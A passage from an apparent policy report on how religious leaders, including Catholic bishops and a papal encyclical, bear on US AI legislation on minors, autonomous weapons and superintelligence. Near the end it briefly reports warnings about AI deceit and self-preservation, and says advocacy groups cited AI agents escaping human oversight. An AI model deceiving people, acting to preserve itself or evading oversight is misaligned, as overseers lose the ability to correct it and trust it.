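Minnesota's bishops supported two bills this year. The National Catholic Register reports that legislators passed one, which requires parental consent before a child under 16 can open a social media account. They did not pass the bill that dealt directly with AI, a ban on recreational chatbots for minors. *Magnifica Humanitas* could not have affected either result, because the state constitution required the legislature to finish by 18 May, a week before the encyclical appeared.

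The encyclical may matter more in Minnesota's next session. Jason Adkins, who runs the bishops' policy office there, said legislative staff had asked its chaplain to lead a study group on the text. This is stronger evidence of access than usual because the staff made the request. Kellerman reports a similar "real hunger" for moral guidance among members of Congress, who he says hear too much from technology executives. On 2 June he sent congressional leaders a summary of the encyclical's policy suggestions on subjects such as inequality, defence, children and workers' rights, and planned to follow up with meetings.

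Politicians have also used the encyclical to support things they were already doing. Senator Amy Klobuchar welcomed Leo's call to protect minors and praised the Take It Down Act, which penalises people who publish intimate images without consent, including AI fakes. The government had begun enforcing that law a few days before the encyclical came out. Hawley and the Democratic senator Mark Warner had already introduced a bill, in November 2025, to make employers report jobs lost to AI. Leo's concern for workers may help them argue for it, but he did not inspire it, and the Senate had not passed it by the summer.

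In a separate appeal about weapons, 20 faith leaders wrote to the heads of the Armed Services committees in both chambers, as Rocco reports in *Faith Leaders Urge Congress to Establish Guardrails on AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons*. They objected that Pentagon guidance calls only for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase is vague enough that a commander might approve a system once and count that approval as judgment for every strike that followed. The signatories wanted clear, enforceable rules because they believe a decision to kill "must never be delegated to a machine".

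Vance has endorsed nearly the same principle. The disagreement is over how much human involvement the law should require, and there is no public sign that the letter changed either committee's position on this. Americans for Responsible Innovation publicised this letter too, along with its own poll, in which 75% of Americans agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgement.

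### Superintelligence and the most capable models

On the day the bishops went to the Capitol, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to the Senate about "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". They asked for binding safety standards set by government, mandatory independent audits of advanced models, and freedom for states to go further. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and FLI. No church, denomination or association of churches signed. The signatory closest to a religious conservative voice was the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank.

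The U.S. Conference of Catholic Bishops' *Positions on Artificial Intelligence* covers family life, work, healthcare, education, politics, war and energy, but does not mention superintelligence or special rules for the most capable models. Individual religious leaders have gone further, most clearly when Kim and Johnnie Moore called for a prohibition on superintelligence. No law has resulted from that call, Moore's 2025 letter to Trump or the Humans First letter.

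The three bills that Hashim and colleagues describe address that concern. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities, which would in effect allow them to ban fully automated AI research. Of the three bills, it comes closest to the religious leaders' red line on superintelligence.

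Celeste Maloy, the SAFE AI Act's one Republican backer, does not appear to have credited her church, The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, or Gerrit W. Gong, one of its apostles, for her support. Most people in Utah, which she represents, belong to the church, and Gong has warned about deceit and self-preservation in AI systems, but he did not ask for this bill or anything like it. The organisations that wrote to the Senate in September gave more immediate reasons to act, citing whistleblowers and AI agents that had escaped human oversight that summer.
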